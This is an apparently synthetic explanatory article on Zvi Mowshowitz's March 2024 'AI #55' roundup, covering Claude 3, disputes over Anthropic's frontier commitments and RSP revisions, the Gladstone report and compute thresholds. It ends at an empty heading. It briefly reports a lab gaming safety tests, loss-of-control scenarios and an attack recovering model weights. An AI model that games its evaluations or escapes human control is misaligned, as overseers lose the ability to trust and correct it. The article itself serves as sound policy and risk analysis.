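# "AI #55: Keep Clauding Along": Claude 3, the Gladstone report and the EU AI Act vote in March 2024

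## What is "AI #55", and what had happened by mid-March 2024?

"AI #55: Keep Clauding Along" is the 14 March 2024 issue of a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz publishes on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had released Claude 3 ten days earlier, on 4 March. On 11 March the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on catastrophic AI risk that the US State Department had commissioned, and on 13 March the European Parliament adopted the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The issue's title plays on the previous week's, *AI #54: Clauding Along* (2024), which covered the Claude 3 release.

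Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz earned a mathematics degree from Columbia University, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally (he entered its Hall of Fame in 2007), worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran a medical research company. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose and largely online network whose members were arguing about whether AI might destroy humanity long before governments became interested. He thinks even the most sceptical sane person should consider that risk very high, and he judges much of the news by whether it raises or lowers it.

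### How an issue works

A typical issue opens with what Mowshowitz calls "mundane utility", the everyday usefulness of language models, and with cases where they fail to provide any. He says he then moves on to everyday harms and new products, and also covers catastrophic and existential risk, which he hopes readers will stay for. AI #55 has 26 headings in roughly that order. Several are recurring headings that he used again two weeks later in *AI #57* (2024).

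Under each heading, Mowshowitz pastes in Twitter posts, paper abstracts and news, then gives a verdict that may be one word or several paragraphs. The entry on copyright is typical. Researchers had asked several models outright for copyrighted text, and GPT-4 complied 44% of the time and Claude 2 16%. The researchers were surprised, but Mowshowitz wasn't, because he too will quote a book on request if he can remember it. He saw little sign that the models had passed the point where this becomes a problem.

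Mowshowitz works fast, and he admits that he trims and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, and that he cannot check every fact. AI #55 contains two corrections. The first withdraws a story from the previous week, that a user had taught Claude 3 the Circassian language from a list of examples, because the model turned out to know some Circassian already. The second concerns an experiment that brought people worried about AI risk together with sceptics to see whether argument would change their views, which it did very little. According to the writer Scott Alexander, the worried group expected AI to become more powerful than humanity in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450, and Mowshowitz wrote that nobody who had the later date in mind could be serious. A participant, Ted Sanders, pointed out in the comments that the question had set a far higher bar, requiring AI to have at least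 as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species. Mowshowitz revised the section and granted that this made the answer more reasonable, though he still thought "never" would make more sense than 2450. The issue is good evidence of what informed people were arguing about that week, but weaker evidence for any single fact in it.

### What the issue contains

Mowshowitz writes most about Claude 3. He gives the AI Act vote, 523 to 46, a few paragraphs, mostly a sour reaction to a celebratory speech, and admits that he had read only part of the law. He put off the Gladstone report because it was 285 pages long and he wanted to give it proper attention.

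He also held off on covering Devin, a coding agent (a program that plans and carries out software tasks on its own) that the start-up Cognition had announced on 12 March. Within a week he had published *On Devin* (2024), where he called it a clear leap over earlier agents on long tasks with many steps. He also asked how anyone would dare to give it a command line on a computer that held their passwords and bank details, and suggested using a second machine with nothing on it worth stealing.

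The smaller items include Figure's humanoid robot, which runs on an OpenAI model, and SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in everyday language in video games. Mowshowitz also reports that Russian state hackers had accessed Microsoft's source code, and that ByteDance had trained a model on 12,000 advanced chips despite American export controls.

The models discussed in AI #55 are now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led the field for a year, and its current version was GPT-4-Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 stood out for how much material it could take in at once, such as long videos or whole codebases. Claude 3 came in three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of capability and price. Mowshowitz summarises a comparison by the developer Sully Omarr, who preferred Opus for writing and ideas, Sonnet for cheap bulk work, Gemini for very long inputs, and GPT-4-Turbo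 for code because it cost less than Opus.

Nobody could say which model was best overall. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, Opus had just tied with GPT-4-Turbo for first place. The site's operators rank one model above another only if the bottom of its 95% confidence interval lies above the top of the other's, so the tie meant that the votes so far did not show which of the two was better.

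Individual users disagreed more sharply. The economist Tyler Cowen praised Opus's economic reasoning, while another economist, Scott Sumner, compared it to a B-level student who can supply the words on a test without knowing what they mean. A researcher who asked Opus why larger models are easier to trick called the reply mind-blowing. Mowshowitz thought it was only a good answer, because its seven explanations were all variants of one idea. He also discussed a dispute over whether Anthropic had broken its word by releasing such a strong model. In March 2024, Devin solved just under 14% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports. As of late 2026, agents running on models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

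### Compute, weights and catastrophe

Training compute came up throughout that month's debates. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word-piece) of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 operations a second, would take about a month to do that much arithmetic.

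A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some legal duty or ban applies. Regulators like this measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Its weakness is that developers keep learning to get more capability from the same compute. In the week of AI #55, the start-up Inflection announced a model that it said approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute, which would be about 8×10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by the word "approaches". To the extent such claims are true, a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year.

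A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Most of the leading companies keep theirs secret and sell access to their models. If a company releases the weights, anyone can run the model and modify it, including its safeguards, and the company cannot take the release back. Elon Musk's company xAI had just promised to release the weights of its model Grok, while the French start-up Mistral was starting to keep those of its best models secret. Mowshowitz expected no particular harm from Grok, but he objected to the habit of releasing weights, which he thought would become irreversibly dangerous if companies kept it up as models improved.

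Google researchers showed that weights can be partly recovered even when a company keeps them secret. For under $20 in ordinary queries, they could reconstruct one layer of each of two smaller OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and the researchers saw no way to extend the attack to the remaining layers.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual account starts from a failure of alignment, in which the system has aims its makers did not intend and resists correction because it would interfere with those aims. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the review he had postponed, Mowshowitz adds a route that doesn't require such a failure. People may gradually give control away, each for sensible reasons, because those who let their AI act freely outcompete those who restrain it.

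An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe can be much smaller. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic defines it as 1,000 or more deaths, or $200 billion or more in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures, uses the looser wording "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". It also requires that the harm come directly from an AI model and would not have happened without it.

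The exact figures come from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users estimated the chance that an AI malfunction would do damage on this scale before 2032. They put it at 10% in March 2024 and at 40% by about October 2025. Mowshowitz thought 10% was low but was wary of the word "malfunction". He predicted that when the first disaster of that size happens, people will say that somebody misused the AI or that anyone could have seen it coming, so it will not count as a malfunction.

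Other researchers use different thresholds for a catastrophe, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), reported on a survey of 272 experts by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. In that survey, an event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The threshold for deaths is a thousand times Mowshowitz's, and the threshold for losses is half his.

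### American oversight in early 2024

The United States had no statute on frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, but President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to inform the Department of Commerce, share the results of its safety tests and explain how it protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The general threshold was nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4's training, so in effect the order was aimed at the next generation of models. It required companies only to report, not to get permission to cross a threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Recent Developments from the Federal Government Relating to AI* (2024), saw both the Gladstone proposals and a House bill on federal agencies'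 own use of AI as apparent continuations of the order.

Much of the technical work fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and standards. In November 2023 the department had announced a US AI Safety Institute there, to test advanced models and write guidance for their developers. The institute had little money. One commenter in AI #55 mentions a recent allocation of $10 million. The White House budget request that week included $65 million for Commerce to carry out the order, and the policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik had heard that $50 million of this was for the institute. The same request included $312 million for construction at NIST, whose buildings Congress and successive administrations had neglected for years.

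For the rest, the government relied on promises from the companies, which had so far done little to keep them. Adam Jones had checked how well they kept their commitments to let outsiders report flaws in their models. Google and Nvidia earned full marks, but a company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and replying to messages.

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), was reportedly about to join the institute. The news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the appointment. Its story relied on at least two anonymous sources and emphasized Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members give priority to AI risk. One source also complained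 that the hiring process was rushed.

Mowshowitz doubted that any crisis existed and called the affair a smear campaign. His doubt was reasonable, since two unnamed people in an agency of about 3,500 do not amount to a revolt. His accusation was weaker, because he had no evidence of who might have organised such a campaign and guessed at two opposite factions. The people he quotes mostly agree that Christiano is competent. Kaushik noted that the order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and he thought Christiano was extremely well qualified for that work. He also noted that NIST had to hire quickly to meet the order's deadlines.

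The economist Eli Dourado worried instead that the appointment would, for better or worse, undermine NIST's reputation as an agency without an ideology. Mowshowitz replied that such remarks are exactly what cause the damage, and that concern about extinction is not an ideology in an office charged with preventing it. This is a fair answer to a charge of bias, but a weaker one to Dourado's point about reputation. NIST's reputation matters because its standards are mostly voluntary, so it needs companies to trust it.

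In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

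## Did Anthropic break its word by releasing Claude 3?

Anthropic never published a promise to stay behind its competitors, so it broke no written commitment when it released Claude 3. But several people who had talked to its leaders believed it had promised not to push the frontier, that is, not to release a model clearly more capable than any already on the market. Anthropic had probably benefited from that belief. A similar dispute began in 2026 over a promise the company had put in writing.

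### How good was Claude 3?

If Claude 3 was no better than its rivals, releasing it would not have broken even a firm promise. Anthropic's launch post claimed "new industry benchmarks" and said that Opus beat its peers on most of the common tests. A commenter quotes the post under *Anthropic AI made the right call* on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main discussion site. Mowshowitz pointed out that the comparison depended on the version of GPT-4, since OpenAI had kept improving it. He thought all the signs suggested that Claude 3 and the current version were close in ability.

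The tie on Chatbot Arena supports him. The voting is blind, so a company's reputation can't sway it. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On such a scale, a model with a ten-point lead should win only about 51% of its contests, and detecting a gap that small takes a great many votes. Opus started behind GPT-4-Turbo and drew level after users had cast another 20,000 votes on Opus and Sonnet. The site's rule for shared ranks is cautious, because two confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. The votes also measure which answers people like, which is only loosely related to the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous.

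The economists Tyler Cowen and Scott Sumner reached very different verdicts on Opus, but they had tested it on different tasks. Sumner tested it on "reasoning from a price change", the mistake of drawing conclusions from a higher price without asking whether supply or demand moved it. He added that most people fail this test too, and thought that was why language models do. Cowen had Opus do Austrian economics and spell out the assumptions behind an argument about the terms of trade, but reported that it failed the exams of Steven Landsburg, an economist known for trick questions. So even Cowen, who admired Opus, didn't think it reasoned reliably, and neither economist showed that it was far ahead of GPT-4.

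### What had Anthropic promised?

Anthropic's main published commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. This limited how fast Anthropic could move, but it could lead the field and still comply. The closest it came in print to a promise about the frontier was in a March 2023 essay, where it said that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

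The evidence from private conversations is more specific but harder to check. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, talked to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and came away believing that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" (quoted by the commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*). The pseudonymous writer Gwern had formed the same understanding from talking to Amodei.

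This is too little evidence for the commenter's claim that Amodei lied to an investor. Moskovitz and Gwern may have heard a promise where Amodei was only describing his plans. Or Amodei may have explained himself badly, changed his mind afterwards, or been vague on purpose. Only the deliberate vagueness would be deceit, though hiding a change of mind from his investors would come close. Still, two quite different people heard the same thing, which carries some weight.

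People remember differently what Anthropic's staff implied. Some recall a general impression that Anthropic meant to stay behind the frontier. Others recall only that the company would think carefully about when to release models, and would advance capabilities where its safety research needed that.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Anthropic had at least heavily implied that it would not "meaningfully advance" the frontier. But he knew of no explicit commitments outside the RSP, and he would have been surprised if anyone senior had been willing to promise to stay behind the frontier. He wanted to know whether Moskovitz's conversation took place before or after the RSP came out. He guessed that until mid-2022 Anthropic did intend to keep up with the frontier without pushing it much, and that it dropped that intention around the turn of the year, perhaps because the release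 of ChatGPT had started a race. His timeline fits Amodei's decision in the summer of 2022, recounted by Futurism, not to release a powerful model that Anthropic had already built.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, mostly accepted Chan's facts. But it bothered him that Chan seemed to give no weight to whether Anthropic had left people with a different impression, or had benefited from it. Such an impression helps Anthropic recruit, since engineers who worry about AI are more willing to join a company that they think isn't racing. Mowshowitz sided with Arnold.

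LessWrong also ran a poll. As Mowshowitz summarises it, voters strongly agreed that Anthropic staff had broadly communicated and implied that they would not advance the frontier, but split on whether anyone had made a commitment. They also strongly agreed that Anthropic had brought forward artificial general intelligence, yet a majority thought the world was better off because Anthropic existed. Mowshowitz would have agreed that it had brought forward artificial general intelligence, but was confused about whether the world was better off. The voters were self-selected and many had read the same arguments, so the poll is poor evidence of what Amodei said. It is much better evidence of what Anthropic's natural supporters had believed, and by that measure the company had misled them, intentionally or not.

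### The letter and the spirit

Mowshowitz argued that the case for Anthropic depends on the hope that its leaders will act against their commercial interests when it matters. If they honour only the letter of what they have said, he argued, the RSP "is worth little", and so are their other statements.

This goes too far as a general claim about the RSP. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to them. Once a legislature turns such a policy into a legal duty, a regulator can enforce its letter whatever the company's motives are. But Mowshowitz was asking what we can infer from the policy about Anthropic's future conduct, and on that question he has the stronger argument. Anthropic wrote the policy, interprets it and can amend it, so it binds the company only as long as its leaders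 want it to.

In an October 2026 reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top": Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He says experience has taught him that this works far better from the frontier, and that Anthropic has held this view for many years. The 11 companies are decent evidence for him, since few would have copied a laboratory that nobody had to compete with. But his argument also makes the old misunderstanding harder to excuse, because if Amodei already believed in 2022 or 2023 that influence depends on being at the frontier, he had a reason to correct investors who thought otherwise.

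Forecasters expected little from such policies in the short run. In March 2024, Metaculus users gave a 4% chance that any lab would pause scaling for safety reasons before 2026, even briefly. They thought it more likely, at 23%, that ARC, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, would find GPT-5 capable of replicating autonomously. No frontier lab announced a pause by the end of 2025, which is consistent with the forecast, although a single outcome can't show whether 4% was a better estimate than 1% or 10%. The LessWrong voters had been more hopeful. They saw a substantial chance that Anthropic would pause at some point, and perhaps even ask others to, but their question had no deadline.

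### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic revised the RSP in October 2024 and twice in the spring of 2025. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the central commitment of the earlier versions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose safety levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. In the new version, Anthropic offers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

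Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reasons in an interview with TIME, quoted by Futurism. The company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This argument is serious because if a careful lab stops while a careless one continues, the world may get the same models a few months later, built with fewer precautions.

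But the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause could only matter when pausing was hard because someone else was racing. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a hostile review, describes the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did it first. It also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. The race to the top could then reverse, with any competitors that copied the promise also copying the retreat.

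In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity expected some readers to be upset. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. It acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The warning in the 2023 policy was narrower. It described loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and ordinary commercial competition is much less serious than that.

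Commenters on a LessWrong post of the same title revisited an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a developer would delay its work "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. One commenter granted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other companies weren't delaying too.

Anthropic's defenders had said much the same about Claude 3, arguing that the company never quite promised and that people inferred too much. That defence is weaker for the 2026 change because Anthropic had published the promise it withdrew, whereas the supposed promise in 2024 existed only in people's memories of conversations. Anthropic withdrew the published promise openly and gave its reasons, which is better than ignoring the policy. Still, Mowshowitz had warned that the RSP would be worth only as much as Anthropic's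 willingness to stand by it when doing so hurt the company, and Anthropic did not stand by the most important part.

Amodei now puts more weight on restraint that applies to everyone. He was one of 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies who signed an open letter on 28 July 2026 calling for a new approach to regulating automated AI development, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). This position is consistent with Kaplan's reasoning, though it places little burden on Anthropic until governments act.

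### "Not a safe AI company"

As of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude models are at or near the top of the field, so the company is clearly not holding back from the frontier. Calvin's complaints, as Mowshowitz lists them, include Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is nearly the opposite of what Moskovitz thought he had heard.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN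 #86*, the Center's newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. By then Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

The unusual mix of signatories includes the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart, several leading critics of AI companies, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories disagree on almost everything except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Their range shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it also means they can't share a view of what the company should do instead, since an accelerationist presumably doesn't object to a lab that declines to pause.

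The word "quietly" is also hard to defend for the February change, because Anthropic announced it publicly and Kaplan explained it to a magazine. The statement's complaint is that Anthropic alone exploits a reputation for safety. Arnold made the same charge about honesty in 2024. The statement doesn't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which are running the same race according to the preamble.

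Amodei had answered several of these points in his reply to Calvin the month before. He defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. But he also listed decisions that had cost the company money: supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were real, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. He concludes that a company can be the best one available and still do less than the situation requires.

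Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he doesn't know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than the next company. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. How hard Anthropic works to change those circumstances is a better test than the number of signatures. If it races only because others do, it should be using its influence to stop the race. Supporting one state law and signing one letter look modest compared with the effort it puts into its business.

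### Should a model deny being conscious?

Claude 3 caused another argument in March 2024 because it sometimes claimed to be conscious when users raised the subject. Tolga Bilge, a forecaster who writes about AI risk, asked why Anthropic hadn't prevented this. Anthropic trained Claude partly on feedback from an AI that judged answers against a written list of principles, called a "constitution". Bilge suggested that the company had forgotten to include a principle about claims of consciousness, wanted the publicity, or wanted people to see AI as a new form of life that deserves consideration.

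Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for long experiments with language models, found it revealing that people now demanded an explanation when a company failed to make its AI deny consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thought it was wrong for both safety and ethical reasons to train models to say they are not people. He thought their current talk was very likely just imitation of humans, but he said nobody knows what is inside them and asked readers to imagine slaveowners training slaves to say they were not people. Mowshowitz wasn't at all worried that Claude was conscious, but he also thought it was a bad idea to tell models what to claim about themselves. He reasoned that if training produces a model that says it is conscious, people should perhaps know that.

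Bilge and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Bilge doubted that a model's statements about itself tell us much, and other observations from that week support this. Claude 3 often identified itself as GPT-4, apparently because its training data contained so much text by or about it. It also told the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that there was a 60% chance it was still in training, and such figures changed when people repeated the question. But training a model to give a fixed answer, whether a claim or a denial, removes even the weak evidence its statements might provide.

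Anthropic takes roughly this position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It says it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and that it doesn't treat Claude's reports of consciousness as evidence, because they have roots in the training data. Anthropic could train Claude to confidently deny that it matters morally, but declines to because it thinks the evidence doesn't support such confidence.

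## What did the Gladstone report claim and propose, and was it convincing?

Gladstone AI argued in its report, which Mowshowitz put off covering in AI #55, that advanced AI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. It proposed that the US government license the most powerful models and ban some of them. The report's evidence of danger gave well-informed readers little reason to change their minds. The plan was more original, but it relied heavily on limits to training compute, which look worse now than they did then.

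Gladstone was a four-person company that briefed American officials on AI. In October 2022 a State Department bureau that deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who had run an AI start-up, wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in three governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the frontier labs. A notice on the first page states that the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government.

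### The evidence from inside the labs

Harris and colleagues focus on two dangers. One is weaponization, in which someone uses an advanced model, perhaps a stolen one, for a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The other is losing control of a model because alignment fails. They think competition makes both worse, because the first company to build AGI may collect most of the profits, which gives companies a reason to put speed before safety.

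Few people dispute that weaponization poses some risk. Loss of control is more contentious, and the authors concede that no direct evidence shows whether a future AGI would behave dangerously or safely. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, pointed out that they rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. He also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who said the year before that there was "no science in X risk" (existential risk). That is too harsh, since nobody can have direct evidence about a system that nobody has built. But the theory was already familiar, so anything new had to come from the interviews.

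One lab employee described to Gladstone a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down, Time reported in a second article, and another feared that their lab couldn't contain an AGI it expected to build soon. Many technical staff thought their labs' security would not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a skilled attacker. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab judged that it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance. Mowshowitz also highlights a story about a major lab that tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls. In GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the labs increasingly hired people who cared more about capabilities than about risks.

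The most quoted numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Gladstone privately asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, and The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The question did not specify a minimum amount of harm, and Mowshowitz wondered whether an AI effort that swung a presidential election would count. Edouard Harris later wrote that the team had asked only "5-10" people and that the 20% was something of an outlier, though those working on the most advanced systems gave the higher numbers.

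Mowshowitz would have thought estimates of 4% to 20% absurdly high if they had been for human extinction within the year. He put his own estimate for a catastrophe by Anthropic's definition near the bottom of that range. No such catastrophe happened in 2024, but this hardly tests the estimates, because even the person who said 20% thought there was an 80% chance of avoiding one.

Mowshowitz largely agreed with Gladstone's picture of the labs, but he had agreed before he read the report. He thought a sceptic could reasonably assume that the few frightening quotations came from the most worried of the 200 people, describing their biggest worries. He wanted statistics, such as the percentage who thought their own lab was unprepared. Jeremie Harris also told Time that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted their employers, which means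 it attracted people who had concerns to report. The interviews show that serious worries existed inside the labs, which matters to an official who had assumed that only outsiders had them, but they can't show how common those worries were.

He also thought the report left out the best arguments against regulation: governments often regulate badly, the law that emerges from lobbying may look little like the draft, and large companies can learn to turn rules to their advantage. He replied that doing nothing was worse, and that regulators could focus narrowly on chips, data centres and very large training runs.

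### Can better evidence change anyone's mind?

The experiment with worried people and sceptics in AI #55 had collected opinions about AI risk much more systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it in April and May 2023 as an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for the study, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

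The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

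The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and thought that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI. Neither misunderstanding nor disbelief in the technology explains the disagreement well. Each side could summarise the other's arguments, and the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, compared with 88% from the concerned group. When the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

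The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. Gladstone offered theory and anonymous testimony, so these sceptics would probably have discounted its evidence even if it had been much better collected.

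AI #55 had put more emphasis on the two groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, which were 2045 and, for the sceptics, 2450. Ted Sanders, who explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was one of the two experts among the sceptics, objected to Mowshowitz's first reading of these dates. He pointed out that the question's wording was demanding and that the 2450 figure came from an odd averaging process. Nobody had asked for the figure a second time, he added, so it couldn't show that the sceptics had refused to change their minds. He found 2450 easier to defend than 2045, given the chances that progress slows, alignment works, regulation holds or wars set technology back.

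In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a member of the team agreed that the question was highly imperfect. The question would also count a future in which people happily let trustworthy AI advisers decide things for them. The two dates therefore reflect how differently the groups imagined the future more than how much danger they saw in it.

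Readers also disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics not changing their minds. The organisers had picked them because they disagreed with the concerned group, so the result is weaker evidence against the case for AI risk than it would have been from a random panel. Sanders replied that it was still some evidence, because people who start with very low estimates could have raised them by a few points after looking harder. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament, who had not been selected for scepticism, had also barely changed their estimates.

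The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025). Most of its questions resolve only in 2030, so the two sides can't be fully scored until then. Even then, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges, it will be unclear how much a good record on the 2030 questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

### The plan

Harris and colleagues divide their plan into five "lines of effort". Under the first, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards, set up an observatory to track advanced AI, and tighten controls on the chip supply chain. Under the second and third, the government would train officials, prepare for emergencies, and pay for safety research and standards. Under the fourth, Congress would create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and establish civil and criminal liability and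 emergency powers. The fifth would extend the rules abroad through treaties and an international agency.

The licensing agency drew the most attention because it could make training a large enough model a crime. The full report gives an example that sorts models into four tiers by training compute. Mowshowitz liked the structure but wanted far higher thresholds.

| Tier | Main rule | Starting point in Gladstone's example (FLOP) | Mowshowitz's alternative (FLOP) |
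|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers may release the weights | None | None |
| 2 | Developers must test the model's ability | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 3 | Developers need approval and must protect the weights | 10^24 | 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | Nobody may train the model | 10^25 | 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the example limit, which would put it in the forbidden tier. Google's Gemini Ultra would also fall in that tier, as would Claude 3, probably. Time described the limit as just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini, so it may have been based on a lower estimate of their compute. Either way, the limit would have stopped progress at roughly the level of March 2024.

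Mowshowitz thought this would mean going backwards, because the government would have to withdraw models that millions of people were using or let their owners keep a permanent monopoly. He expected low thresholds to drive developers to Britain and other friendly countries, and to make an international agreement harder to reach. He complained that the report never explained why China would sign one.

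Edouard Harris replied in the comments that all the numbers were examples showing how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the report's principles. The report's summary also describes the regime as an example, with regulators expected to set their own thresholds and keep updating them. Mowshowitz was sorry to have missed this, but answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that an example should be something its author would choose.

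The numbers are also hard to separate entirely from the principles, because anyone who accepts the principles and the assumptions behind the example will end up near the same thresholds.

### How the breakout calculation works

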